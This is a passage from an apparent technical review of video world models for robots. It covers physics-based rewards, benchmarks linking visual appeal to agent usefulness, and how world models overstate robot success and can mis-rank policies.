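| Choice | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2 Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| WMReward | 42.9 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SPAR, frozen copies only | 40.8 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| SPAR | 44.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 |

The third row gives a reason for caution about judge-based tests. This version of SPAR scores only the frozen copies, not how the video moves, yet it matches the full method on the judge-based VideoPhy-2 Hard. On Physics-IQ Verified, which compares videos with recordings, it does little better than chance. The full method's gain on Physics-IQ Verified is therefore better evidence of improved physics than its result on VideoPhy-2 Hard.

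Subtracting the error on frozen copies doesn't remove every incentive for stillness. A completely frozen video is identical to its own frozen copies, so its reward is exactly zero. It would beat any moving video whose motion is harder to predict than its still frames. *SPAR* also acknowledges that selection can't correct an error that all the candidates share. For example, if a world model never shows the gripper missing its target, generating more videos won't help.

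### The cost in prompt fit

A physics reward that ignores the prompt can select a believable video of the wrong event. When Yuan and colleagues used WMReward to choose among eight Magi-1 videos made from text, the share that passed an automatic physics check rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, but the share that passed the check for prompt fit fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. People who compared Magi-1's videos did not notice this loss, although they judged a smaller set, made with a version that also used the reward to guide generation.

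Meng and colleagues studied the same trade-off in DPO. They generated two videos for each of 10,000 prompts, had an automatic judge choose the one with better physics, and scored both for prompt fit. In 51.5% of pairs, the video with better physics fitted the prompt less well. Two unrelated qualities would disagree in about half of all pairs, so this figure suggests that physics and prompt fit were nearly independent in these videos, and that choosing for one did not protect the other. Meng and colleagues instead describe the result as a systematic conflict.

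Their remedy gives less weight to pairs in which the two qualities disagree. If the winner's prompt score is lower than the loser's by $\delta$, the pair's loss is multiplied by

$$W = e^{-\delta/0.02}.$$

A gap of 0.02 reduces a pair's weight to 37%, and a gap of 0.06 to 5%. Training also leaves out these pairs for the first third of its 3,000 steps.

Ignoring the conflict did little measured harm. Plain DPO on the physics pairs lowered VBench's score for prompt fit from 77.5 to 77.0, while VideoPhy-2's rose from 3.06 to 3.07 out of 5. The weighted method with delayed pairs scored 78.3 on VBench and 3.13 on VideoPhy-2 for prompt fit, and its physics score was 3.78, compared with 3.76 for plain DPO. One intermediate setting, which should have behaved more like plain DPO, scored only 73.6 for prompt fit on VBench, so variation between training runs may be larger than the effect the method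 is meant to fix. Meng and colleagues also report doubling the base model's pass rate on VideoPhy-2's 180 hard prompts from 3.9% to 7.8%, or from about 7 videos to 14.

The trade-off matters most to developers who generate training videos from instructions and need each video to show the requested task. For an action-conditioned world model, a physics reward that does not depend on the prompt avoids one source of success bias.

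### The missed grasp under each reward

Suppose a world model generates two equally clean videos of the missed grasp, one that falsely shows a pick-up and one that correctly shows the miss. The table shows how each reward would treat the false pick-up.

| Reward | Score of the false pick-up compared with the true miss |
|---|---|
| Recovered actions | About the same, because the gripper makes the same movements |
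| Preference for real videos | Lower if the real video shows this attempt, but perhaps higher if it only shares the caption |
| Physics judge | About the same, or higher if the judge also checks the prompt |
| Distance from the true path | Lower, because the fruit should have stayed on the table |
| Constant acceleration | Unrelated to which outcome is true |
| Predictability | Higher or lower, depending on which outcome the feature predictor expects |

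Choosing the most predictable of many videos is especially risky. Suppose the grasp succeeds in 60% of real attempts, the world model reproduces that rate, and the reward always ranks a pick-up above a miss. The highest-scoring of 16 videos would then show a miss about once in 2.3 million cases. If the reward always ranked a miss higher, perhaps because the fruit stays still, the highest-scoring video would show a pick-up in only 0.03% of cases. A developer who wants to know how often a policy succeeds should not select videos this way.

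Distance from the true path detects the false pick-up most reliably. But even a perfect accuracy reward can distort how often each outcome appears. Suppose a video earns 1 point if it matches the recorded outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and the model can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. For the grasp that works 60% of the time, a video of a pick-up earns 0.6 points on average and a video of a miss earns 0.4. By the reweighting formula with $\beta = 0.5$, tuning raises the share of videos that show a pick-up from 60% to 69%. For a grasp that works 30% of the time, tuning lowers that share from 30% to 16%.

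Such a model would still rank the two grasps correctly, but to predict their real success rates it would also need training with the ordinary prediction loss on recordings that include failures.

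## Whether better-looking world models help agents more

Most benchmarks for world models score only the video. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Only four of them turn a model's predictions into actions and measure how well the agent does. At least three of those four also score how the videos look, so they can test whether the best-looking world model is also the most useful.

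### Planning with generated video

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, put different video models into the same planning loop. A planner proposes several plans, and a program translates each into whatever the video model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or low-level actions. The model generates a video of each plan's result, and the planner picks plan

$$m^* = \arg\max_m\; S\big(A^{(m)}, V^{(m)} \mid o, g\big),$$

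where $A^{(m)}$ is a plan, $V^{(m)}$ its video, $o$ what the agent sees now, $g$ the goal, and $S$ the planner's score. The agent carries out the plan or its first few steps, looks again and repeats the loop. In most tests, one vision-language model both proposes the plans and scores them.

The four tasks all take place in simulators:

- **Recognition** (551 episodes). The agent must name an object that it first sees from an extreme angle or largely hidden. Generated views help it choose where to move and also serve as extra evidence about the object.
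- **Navigation** (144 episodes). The agent must get within half a metre of the spot where a given picture was taken.
- **Question answering** (184 questions). The agent explores a home before answering a question about it.
- **Manipulation** (200 episodes). A robot arm pushes buttons, slides a block, fits an object onto a peg or stacks cups.

Zhang and colleagues score visual quality by averaging the outputs of two networks, one for beauty and one for image quality. Both learned to match human preferences, so the score is close to what a developer would use to tune for appeal. A separate score measures predictive accuracy, though they call it controllability. It compares the generated view with what the agent would really see after the same actions, and equals one minus LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look.

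They tested six open video models as released and again after further training on about 40,000 examples of actions and the views that followed. The table gives success rates in percent.

| World model | Recognition, as released | Recognition, trained on actions | Navigation, as released | Navigation, trained on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.27 | – | 35.42 | – |
| SVD | 57.71 | 60.98 | 40.28 | 43.05 |
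| LTX-Video | 56.08 | 57.53 | 36.81 | 38.89 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.35 | 60.25 | 36.81 | 41.67 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.26 | 62.61 | 38.19 | 45.14 |
| Wan2.2, small | 55.35 | 56.26 | 38.88 | 38.89 |
| Wan2.2, large | 59.53 | 62.43 | 43.05 | 46.53 |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.79 | – | – | – |

Action training improved recognition with all six models and navigation with five. With Wan2.1, the agent succeeded in 24 more recognition episodes. The large Wan2.2 had learned from far more web video than Wan2.1, but the two performed almost the same at recognition after the same action training. More controllable models also had higher success rates, while some models with attractive pictures helped the agent little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality.

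### Runway's lead

Runway Gen4 had the best result in recognition, which complicates that conclusion. It is a commercial video generator that takes only text prompts, and Zhang and colleagues did not train it on actions. It beat the trained Wan2.1 by only 12 episodes, which could be luck, but a strong general video model can evidently match models trained on the agent's own actions, at least in this task.

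Recognition may suit a model that produces convincing images but places the camera imprecisely. A convincing side view of an object can help an agent name it even if the camera is slightly in the wrong place, but that error would hinder a navigating agent more. Zhang and colleagues tested Runway only on recognition, so its performance on other tasks is unknown.

The gains from action training also have more than one possible cause, because the trained models received a full panorama while the released versions received only the front view. When Zhang and colleagues trained SVD on the front view alone, its recognition rate was 57.89%, one episode better than with no training. The panorama therefore accounts for nearly all of SVD's gain. Wan2.1 kept most of its gain when trained on the front view, reaching 62.25%.

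Training also taught the models what the simulated homes look like, which affects the controllability score. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, counts LPIPS among the measures of appearance, which don't test whether a model gets cause and effect right. A model that had learned the simulator's lighting and wall colours would score higher even if it followed the agent's turns no better. The results are good evidence that agents benefit from views close to the true ones, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from following the controls more closely.

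### Manipulation

World models helped much less when a robot had to touch things. The language-model planner succeeded in 44.5% of manipulation episodes without a world model and in 46.5% with the best one, a difference of four episodes in 200. World models without action training gave it no advantage. Contact is hard to predict, but the planner also needed predictions less here because Zhang and colleagues gave it the objects' exact positions.

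With a weaker base policy, success rose from 24% to 44.7%. This policy generates arm movements directly, and Zhang and colleagues had removed its text input so that it would propose more varied plans. It therefore acted without reading the instruction, while the step that chose among the videos did take the goal into account. Some of the gain probably came from finally telling the robot what to do. (A single run of 200 episodes can't produce exactly 44.7%, so this comparison may use a different number of trials.)

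A fairer baseline would use the same number of proposed plans and the same chooser, but no video. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends a matched baseline like this for every such result. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the video and how much from considering several plans.

### How well visual scores predict usefulness

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They scored the models' videos on 16 measures, from sharpness and beauty to the accuracy of the arm's path, and averaged these into a combined score. They also recruited 70 people to rate videos.

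Six of the models then went through two practical tests, which used the tasks of adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. In the first test, each model generated 25 attempts per task as training data for a policy. In the second, each model served as a planner. It predicted the future from an instruction, and another network turned the prediction into robot actions.

The combined score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data, and 0.360 with success in planning. Shang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between how good a video looks and how useful it is.

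The combined score is a poor test of that claim because it mixes appeal with accuracy. The table therefore also includes correlations for some of the separate measures, calculated from the published results for the same six models.

| Measure of the videos | Success of policies trained on the data | Success in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Image quality | 0.83 | 0.18 |
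| Beauty | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Interaction, rated by a VLM judge | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of the arm's path | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Path accuracy predicted planning no better than image quality did, so visual appeal isn't the only measure weakly linked to planning. The planning test itself may be the reason, because all six models planned badly and small differences among poor planners are hard to predict from any measure. The models averaged between 10.5% and 20.5% across the two tasks, while an ordinary policy trained on real data averaged about 72%.

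Six models are also far too few to estimate these correlations reliably. A correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.91, and leaving out the weakest model, Genie Envisioner, cuts the combined score's correlation with data value from 0.60 to 0.32. A developer who chose the model with the highest combined score or the best image quality would have picked WoW, which had the best average in both practical tests. One who chose by beauty would have picked TesserAct, whose training data produced one of the weakest policies.

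### Attractive videos of the wrong movement

Among the 14 models, the sharpest contrast is between Google's Veo 3.1 and CtrlWorld, an action-conditioned robot model. A VLM judge gave Veo the highest score for realistic interaction between robot and objects, 0.79, compared with 0.62 for CtrlWorld. But Veo scored only 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path, while CtrlWorld scored 0.48.

This comparison is unfair to Veo in two ways. CtrlWorld received the robot's actions, while Veo received a text instruction that many movements would satisfy. Veo could show the arm reaching the bottle by a sensible route and still lose points because the recorded arm took a different one. Shang and colleagues also trained every model that had available training code on the robot recordings, but closed models such as Veo didn't get this training. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *WorldArena 2.0*,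 an extension of the benchmark, that path scores don't give a controlled comparison between text-driven and action-driven models.

Veo looks less unusual beside other text-driven models. TesserAct scored 0.14 for path accuracy and RoboMaster 0.12, although both specialise in robots. But the kind of input doesn't fully explain the scores. CogVideoX, a text-driven model that Shang and colleagues trained on the recordings, scored 0.35, while the action-driven version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 0.29.

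The appeal scores are also a flawed guide for robots because a model can raise its score by making the scene look better than the robot's camera would show it. The four models with the closest overall resemblance to the recordings scored between 0.35 and 0.45 for image quality, while Veo scored 0.66. The simulator's pictures are probably plain, so a model that reproduces them faithfully gets a modest score.

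Shang and colleagues also used two action-conditioned models in place of the simulator to estimate the success rates of five policies. CtrlWorld's estimates followed the simulator's more closely than Cosmos-Predict2.5's did, although Cosmos-Predict2.5 makes sharper pictures. CtrlWorld's close agreement with the simulator may not carry over to real robots. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation between its predicted success rates and the real ones was only 0.33.

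### People's ratings and machine ratings

Human judgement may predict usefulness better than these automatic scores do. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had video models generate videos of a robot arm doing 101 household tasks. A program tracked the gripper in each video, converted its path into robot commands and ran them in a simulator.

Across eleven model versions, physical plausibility scores from VLM judges had almost no correlation with task success (−0.03). LTX 2.3 had the highest plausibility score but completed the fewest tasks (3.9%). *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that videos with nearly perfect plausibility scores on PAI-Bench had widely different results when a robot executed them.

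Zhao and colleagues write that their human ratings confirm the pattern, but their tables suggest that people saw much of what the VLM judges missed. Four annotators rated videos from 1 to 5. Across the eleven versions, their average ratings correlated with success at about 0.64 for physical plausibility and about 0.88 for how well they expected the robot's attempt to turn out.

This supports the hope that human feedback can teach a model useful physics, if developers ask raters about physics as well as which clip they prefer.

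The conversion from video to robot commands also affects these numbers. When Zhao and colleagues put recordings of real simulator runs through the same process, the robot succeeded only 60.4% of the time, mostly because the conversion program misjudged depth. *RoboProbe* (2026) warns that such programs may fail on distorted robots or unfamiliar movements, so a failed attempt isn't always the video model's fault. Clean, stable videos are easier to track, which could by itself make well-rated videos succeed more often.

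One result suggests that a world model can learn how robots look without learning how to use them. Further training on robot footage raised people's physics ratings for Wan2.2 from 2.55 to 2.90, but its success rate stayed between 4% and 5%. Training on views paired with actions did help agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The plain footage may not have raised the success rate because it didn't link actions to their results, although the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

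### A minimum level of visual quality

An agent can't learn much from a video in which the gripper dissolves into the background. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025), which turns generated videos into actions for a real robot, compared four video models by the share of their videos that were usable for this purpose. It concludes that reliable manipulation needs higher-quality video that is faithful to the task.

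*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) requires clips to pass checks for serious visual faults before anything else counts. It separately scores how well a clip follows the robot's commands. In more than 10,000 clips from models early in their training, the check for a visible gripper rejected 7.3% and the check for an intact arm rejected 3.5%. Poor image quality ruled out only 0.9%, and jerky motion 0.4%.

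If visual quality matters mainly up to such a minimum, it should predict usefulness well across a mix of good and bad models, but poorly among models that all meet that minimum. Tuning for visual appeal could then help a model that still produces broken arms but do little for one that doesn't.

Measuring appeal one frame at a time ignores the order of the frames. When Jin and colleagues gave the true future frames of the bottle task to the network that turns predictions into actions, the robot succeeded 66% of the time. With the same frames in random order, success fell to 33%, about the same as the 32% it achieved with no future frames. Shuffling doesn't change how any single frame looks, so it wouldn't change a score that averages over single frames, like the one Zhang and colleagues use.

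The test also shows how much room there is for better prediction. In Shang and colleagues' planning test on the same task, the robot succeeded 1% to 20% of the time with the world models' own predictions, less often than with no prediction, which suggests that the predictions misled it. But the comparison is loose because each world model had its own network for choosing actions.

### What a camera can't see

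Video doesn't show some of the information a robot needs. A gripper holding a bottle can look the same whether or not the bottle is about to slip. To test whether world models can predict contact, Jin and colleagues extended three of them to generate readings from a simulated touch sensor along with the video. The touch similarity score in the table is higher when the predicted readings look more like the true ones. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

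| Model | Touch similarity | Insert an HDMI plug | Lift a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.746 | 100% | 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.456 | 0% | 0% |
| Vidar | 0.278 | 70% | 0% |
| Policy without a world model | – | 20% | 80% |

Vidar's touch predictions matched the true readings least closely, but it inserted the plug in seven of ten trials, while Genie Envisioner never did. Jin and colleagues suggest that timing explains this. On a separate measure of whether a model predicted contact at the right moments, Vidar scored 95.3% and Genie Envisioner 87.6%. This is another case of objective mismatch, since a prediction can be close on average and still be wrong at the moment that determines whether the task succeeds.

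But good timing wasn't enough for any of the three models to do well in the bottle task, where the policy without a world model did far better. A 0% success rate in ten trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

On a real robot, adding a touch sensor to a model called FastWAM raised its success at picking up a potato chip from 3 to 9 out of 20 trials, and at wiping a table from 4 to 6. The samples are small, but the larger gain came in the task where a slightly wrong grip breaks the object. People voting on videos can't see pressure, so their votes can't reward a model for predicting it correctly.

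### Why these rankings can't settle the effect of tuning

None of these benchmarks compares a model before and after preference tuning. As an earlier example showed, tuning can make a model's physics less accurate even when appeal and physical accuracy are strongly correlated across models. Similarly, a weak correlation between appeal and usefulness doesn't show whether tuning makes a model more or less useful to agents.

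As in that example, let a model's appeal be $A = k + s$, where $k$ is its general ability and $s$ the boost from tuning. But suppose its usefulness is $U = c - \lambda s$, where $c$ depends on how well its developers taught it about actions, and $\lambda$ is the usefulness lost for each point of appeal that tuning adds. If $k$, $s$ and $c$ vary independently, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3, the correlation between appeal and usefulness is

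$$\frac{-\lambda}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{9+\lambda^2}}.$$

The correlation is −0.1 if tuning removes one point of usefulness for each point of appeal it adds ($\lambda = 1$), zero if tuning has no effect on usefulness, and 0.1 if tuning adds one point of usefulness for each point of appeal. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from zero would take nearly 800 models, and Shang and colleagues had six.

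Given these results, a high appeal score is weak evidence that a world model will help a robot, particularly in tasks that involve contact. Developers who choose by appeal alone could pass over a plainer but more useful model, even if preference tuning does not make a model's physics less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' planning loop, whose code is public, could also test tuning directly. Anyone with copies of a video model from before and after tuning could run both with the same planner, plans and episodes. Repeated runs would show whether a difference in success came from the tuning or from chance. This would take much less compute than training new policies, but it would show only how tuning affects planning.

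## Whether world models predict a robot's failures

Developers can use a world model to spot a weak policy only if it shows the policy failing. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test whether world models do this. WorldOracle, the source of the missed-grasp example, replays recorded actions in a world model and compares the generated video with what really happened. WorldFailBench runs policies inside a world model and checks whether they fail in the same ways and under the same conditions as they do outside it.

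### Replaying real attempts

Duan and colleagues recorded 335 episodes, almost ten hours, of two-armed robots (AgiBot G2 and YAM) and human hands moving fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers. In 275 episodes, people controlled the robot or did the task by hand. These episodes each last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. In the other 60, a trained policy controlled the AgiBot.

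A world model receives the first frame and the full list of actions, then generates the whole episode without seeing another real frame. Four measures, each from 0 to 100, compare the result with the recording:

- Physical state correctness concerns outcomes. At the end of each attempt, GPT-5.5 checks the generated frame against statements that are true of the real one, such as "The banana is on the table."
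- Spatial alignment measures how close the arms and objects stay to their real positions throughout the episode.
- Key-area fidelity measures how closely the arms and objects resemble the real ones, ignoring the background.
- Multi-view coherence checks the arm's position in three camera views, for models that generate all three.

When 119 people compared pairs of generated videos with the real recording, their choices agreed with these measures 88% to 93% of the time.

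Duan and colleagues tested seven action-conditioned models, five of them on robots. They first trained those five on further recordings of each robot. About 20% of the attempts in the AgiBot recordings failed or were clumsy, so the models had some chance to learn what failure looks like. The table shows the models' results on the human-operated AgiBot episodes.

| Model | Physical state, first 30 seconds | Physical state, whole episode | Spatial alignment, first 30 seconds | Spatial alignment, whole episode |
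|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| CtrlWorld | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The models tracked the robot much better than the things it touched. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3's spatial alignment scores were 89.4 for the arms and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim's were 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on every kind of robot or hand. The commands almost determine where the arm goes, whereas predicting how the object moves requires physics. In one generated video, the arm stayed close to its real path, but a drawer that the real robot had closed was still open.

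All the models also got worse over time as errors built up. Cosmos 3's average score on the first three measures fell from 54.0 at 30 seconds to 26.6 at two minutes, while IRASim's fell from 49.2 to 35.0, so Cosmos 3 was the better choice for 30 seconds but not for two minutes.

GE-Sim declined least. It draws the gripper's commanded path onto the image, which may help, but its developers had also pretrained it on an earlier AgiBot robot. On the YAM robot, its lead over the next best model shrank from about 20 points to 7. Two of Duan's co-authors also helped build GE-Sim. Duan and colleagues present their explanations for the differences between models as hypotheses.

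WorldOracle's published scores combine failed and successful attempts, so they show that models often get outcomes wrong but not how often models show a failed attempt succeeding. With 40% failures, a model that always showed success would get about 60% of attempts right. The physical-state score also gives credit for objects that never moved, such as a second banana on the table.

### Where success turns into failure

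In WorldOracle the actions are fixed in advance, but a policy tested inside a world model reacts to what the model generates, so an early mistake in the video can change everything the robot does next. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this situation by running the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator (RoboTwin for two arms, LIBERO for one) or a real G1 humanoid robot. Tao Dacheng, who argued that developers judge robots' models by a standard made for people, co-wrote the paper.

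Their boundary test looks for small changes in a scene that make a policy stop working. Starting from a scene where the policy succeeds, they moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 points, 60 pairs for each simulator. Then they estimated the rates again from ten new runs per step, so that lucky streaks in the first runs wouldn't count. If $S(x_1)$ and $S(x_2)$ are the success rates in the two scenes, the changes to compare are

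$$\Delta_{\text{ref}} = S_{\text{ref}}(x_1) - S_{\text{ref}}(x_2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wm}} = S_{\text{wm}}(x_1) - S_{\text{wm}}(x_2).$$

A world model understates the change when $|\Delta_{\text{wm}}| < |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|$. Across seven models and 60 RoboTwin pairs, this happened in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Two of the world models showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change, and four showed an increase.

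The 95.2% figure sounds worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with large changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. A model also counts as understating a change if it puts the change in slightly the wrong place. Suppose a policy really stops working when a cup moves from 20 to 24 cm, but a world model shows it stopping between 24 and 28 cm. The model is only a few centimetres off, but it shows no change between the two positions tested, 20 and 24 cm. The 420 comparisons also share scenes, so they aren't independent.

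The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in 69% of cases when an object moved, 59% when it turned and 76% when it changed size. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave 95% to 100%. In LIBERO, no model exceeded 18% for any kind of change, which is mostly a sign that the models showed little or no difference between the two scenes.

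A world model can understate the effect of a change and still show too little success. In one LIBERO task, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models showed the policy failing every time at both angles.

Policies also failed in different ways in the world models than in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues separated planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In RoboTwin, the models' rates for these failures were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between two sets of simulator runs. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs. In DreamDojo, that figure was 6% and most failures happened when the robot put a block down, so a developer who relied on DreamDojo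 would have worked on placing blocks instead of grasping them.

On the G1 robot, Zhang and colleagues compared types and stages of failure on two tasks, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and putting clothes in a basket, but didn't run the boundary test. Each task had its own four versions of a policy, and each version made 50 real attempts, with success rates from 28% to 78%. In six world models, the frequencies of planning and execution failures differed from the real ones by 9 to 24 points, somewhat less than in RoboTwin. A model that did well on one task could do badly on the other. A2World's failure-type frequencies had a correlation of 0.51 with the real ones across the four sweeping policies, but −0.21 across the four clothes policies. Both correlations are imprecise because there were only four policies per task, and there was no second set of real runs to show how much of the disagreement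 was chance.

### Four possible causes of success bias

Success bias could come from training on successful demonstrations, weak control by the actions, errors that accumulate during a rollout, or preference tuning. *MiraBench* offers a formula that connects the first two:

$$p(v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a).$$

The first factor is what usually follows a starting scene $o$ in the training data, and the second is what the model has learned about the effect of the actions $a$. If demonstrations nearly always end in success, the model will predict failure only when the actions are strong evidence of it.

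Preference tuning multiplies the same odds by another factor, so its effect can look just like the others. The table gives an invented example in which the commands send the gripper past the fruit, so every video should show a miss. In the model, the commands count as 3-to-1 evidence of a miss under weak control and 50-to-1 evidence under strong control. Tuning multiplies the odds of a pick-up by 7.39, as in the earlier example.

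| Successes in the training data | Preference tuning | False pick-ups, weak control | False pick-ups, strong control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 75% | 15% |
| 90% | Yes | 96% | 57% |
| 50% | No | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | Yes | 71% | 13% |

A world model that shows false pick-ups in about 70% of its videos could be an untuned model trained on one-sided data or a preference-tuned model trained on balanced data. Both benchmarks test finished models, so they can't distinguish these two cases. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, and so far they have done this mainly for the training data.

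Weak control over objects doesn't always produce false successes. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated interactions that included many failed grasps. Their baseline was a video that repeated the first frame. The best model's error in predicting the paths of objects was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models tended to leave objects near their starting positions even when the gripper had actually pushed or turned them.

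This may explain why some models in WorldFailBench overpredicted failure so heavily. If a model has learned that arms move but not that grasped objects move with them, it will show every grasp failing. In a LIBERO task that begins with picking up a can of soup, DreamDojo showed the policies failing at that first grasp in 98% to 100% of runs, when the true rates were 18% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues had trained all their models further on expert demonstrations, so training on successes doesn't guarantee a bias toward predicting success either.

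Accumulated error is similarly ambiguous. WorldOracle's scores for different video lengths show that errors grow as videos get longer, but an error such as a fruit slowly dissolving in the gripper makes the robot look worse rather than better.

No study here isolates the effect of preference tuning. Both benchmarks also trained most of their models further before testing, which could have weakened any effect of earlier tuning.

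### Adding failed attempts to the training data

*World Models Dream of Success* provides the clearest evidence on training data. Its method, CureWM, teaches a model what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. It takes a successful demonstration and alters the actions from some point on, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper early. A robot or simulator then carries out the altered actions to test whether they fail. The model trains on the failures and the altered attempts that still succeed.

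One test used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a success value along with the future. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, the model rated 79.5% of failed attempts as likely successes after further training on the usual data. With CureWM's data and the same number of training steps, that fell to 30.2%. But the share of successful attempts that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

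In a test with a real robot arm, a program judged whether the generated video of each failed attempt ended up looking more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. The model trained only on successful demonstrations made 27 of 30 failures look like successes, compared with 10 of 30 for the model trained with CureWM. For the first half of the test, three people also judged the videos without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 8 of 15 failures to be successes before CureWM training and none afterwards. The samples are small, and the CureWM model trained on more distinct recordings than the comparison model did.

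The kind of failure in the training data mattered as well as the number. In another LIBERO comparison, one training set included 140 altered demonstrations and the other included 140 ordinary failures by a policy. After training, the average gap between the model's ratings of successful and failed attempts was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. The ordinary failures had mostly lowered the model's ratings of all attempts. An altered demonstration begins the same way as a success, so the model has to use the actions to tell them apart. This suggests that weak action control is part of the problem, although the two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures.

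*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) similarly argues for training on near-successes, because they force a model to learn small differences in position and resemble policies' real mistakes. It uses a training set of 35,000 simulated attempts with mixed outcomes and adds about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task.

Zhao and colleagues generated 62,000 simulated attempts by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful grasps. They trained three models on a selection in which nearly half of the segments came from failed attempts. The error in the path of objects fell by about a quarter for Cosmos 3 Nano and LingBot-VA. For Cosmos 3, extra losses that focus on the contact area and on points on the objects' surfaces brought the total reduction to 28%. But DreamDojo's object-path error rose by 23%, even though the model became better at predicting the gripper.

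Part of the gain is also unrelated to failure. With the full method, Cosmos 3's error fell by 21% on clips related to failures and by 37% on the rest, so the model probably learned much about the simulator in general. In a narrower comparison that better isolates the effect of failures, Zhao and colleagues added attempts in which the gripper closes without securing the object, and the error on such contacts fell by 18%. Successful grasps were still the best training data for predicting that a held object stays held, so a developer needs both successful and failed attempts.

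Predicting failures more accurately doesn't always make a robot perform better. Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, and in one experiment with CureWM's data, its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Longer training raised it to 26.

### When a biased model can still rank policies

A developer choosing between two policies needs to know which one is better, and a biased model may still get that right. Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate, $h$ the share of its failures that the model shows as successes, and $m$ the share of its successes that the model shows as failures. The success rate in the model is then

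$$q = s(1-m) + (1-s)h = h + (1-h-m)\,s.$$

If $h$ and $m$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a better policy always gets a higher $q$, but the differences between policies shrink by the factor $1-h-m$.

The LIBERO-Goal results show how much this factor matters. After ordinary training, $h$ was 0.795 and $m$ was 0.310, which add up to more than 1. If those rates held for two policies that really succeed 60% and 80% of the time, the model would rate them at 73% and 71%, in the wrong order. With CureWM's data, it would rate them at 49% and 56%. The order is now right, but a reliable comparison would take nearly 1,000 rollouts per policy, against about 80 in the real world. (*World Models Dream of Success* didn't test policy ranking, so this is an extrapolation from its altered demonstrations.)

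The harder problem is that $h$ probably differs between policies. The model is more likely to show a false success when a policy misses by a few millimetres than when it misses by a hand's width. Suppose the first policy succeeds 60% of the time and the model shows 80% of its failures as successes, while the second succeeds 70% of the time and the model shows 30% of its failures as successes. If the model shows every real success correctly, the first policy will score 92% and the second 79%, so the worse policy will rank higher. Preference tuning can reverse a ranking in the same way, as the earlier example of uglier failures showed.

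Google DeepMind had more encouraging results. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it would follow a sequence of robot poses and show four camera views at once. They then used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

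Veo's success rates were lower than the real ones, the opposite of success bias. But they had a strong linear relationship with the real rates, and Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, so it was still useful for choosing a policy.

To score rankings, Choromanski and colleagues use the mean maximum rank violation. For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_1, \dots, R_n$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbf{1}[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

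The penalty for ranking two policies in the wrong order grows with the gap between their real success rates. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 60%, 70% and 90% and the model swaps the first two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average to a score of about 0.07.

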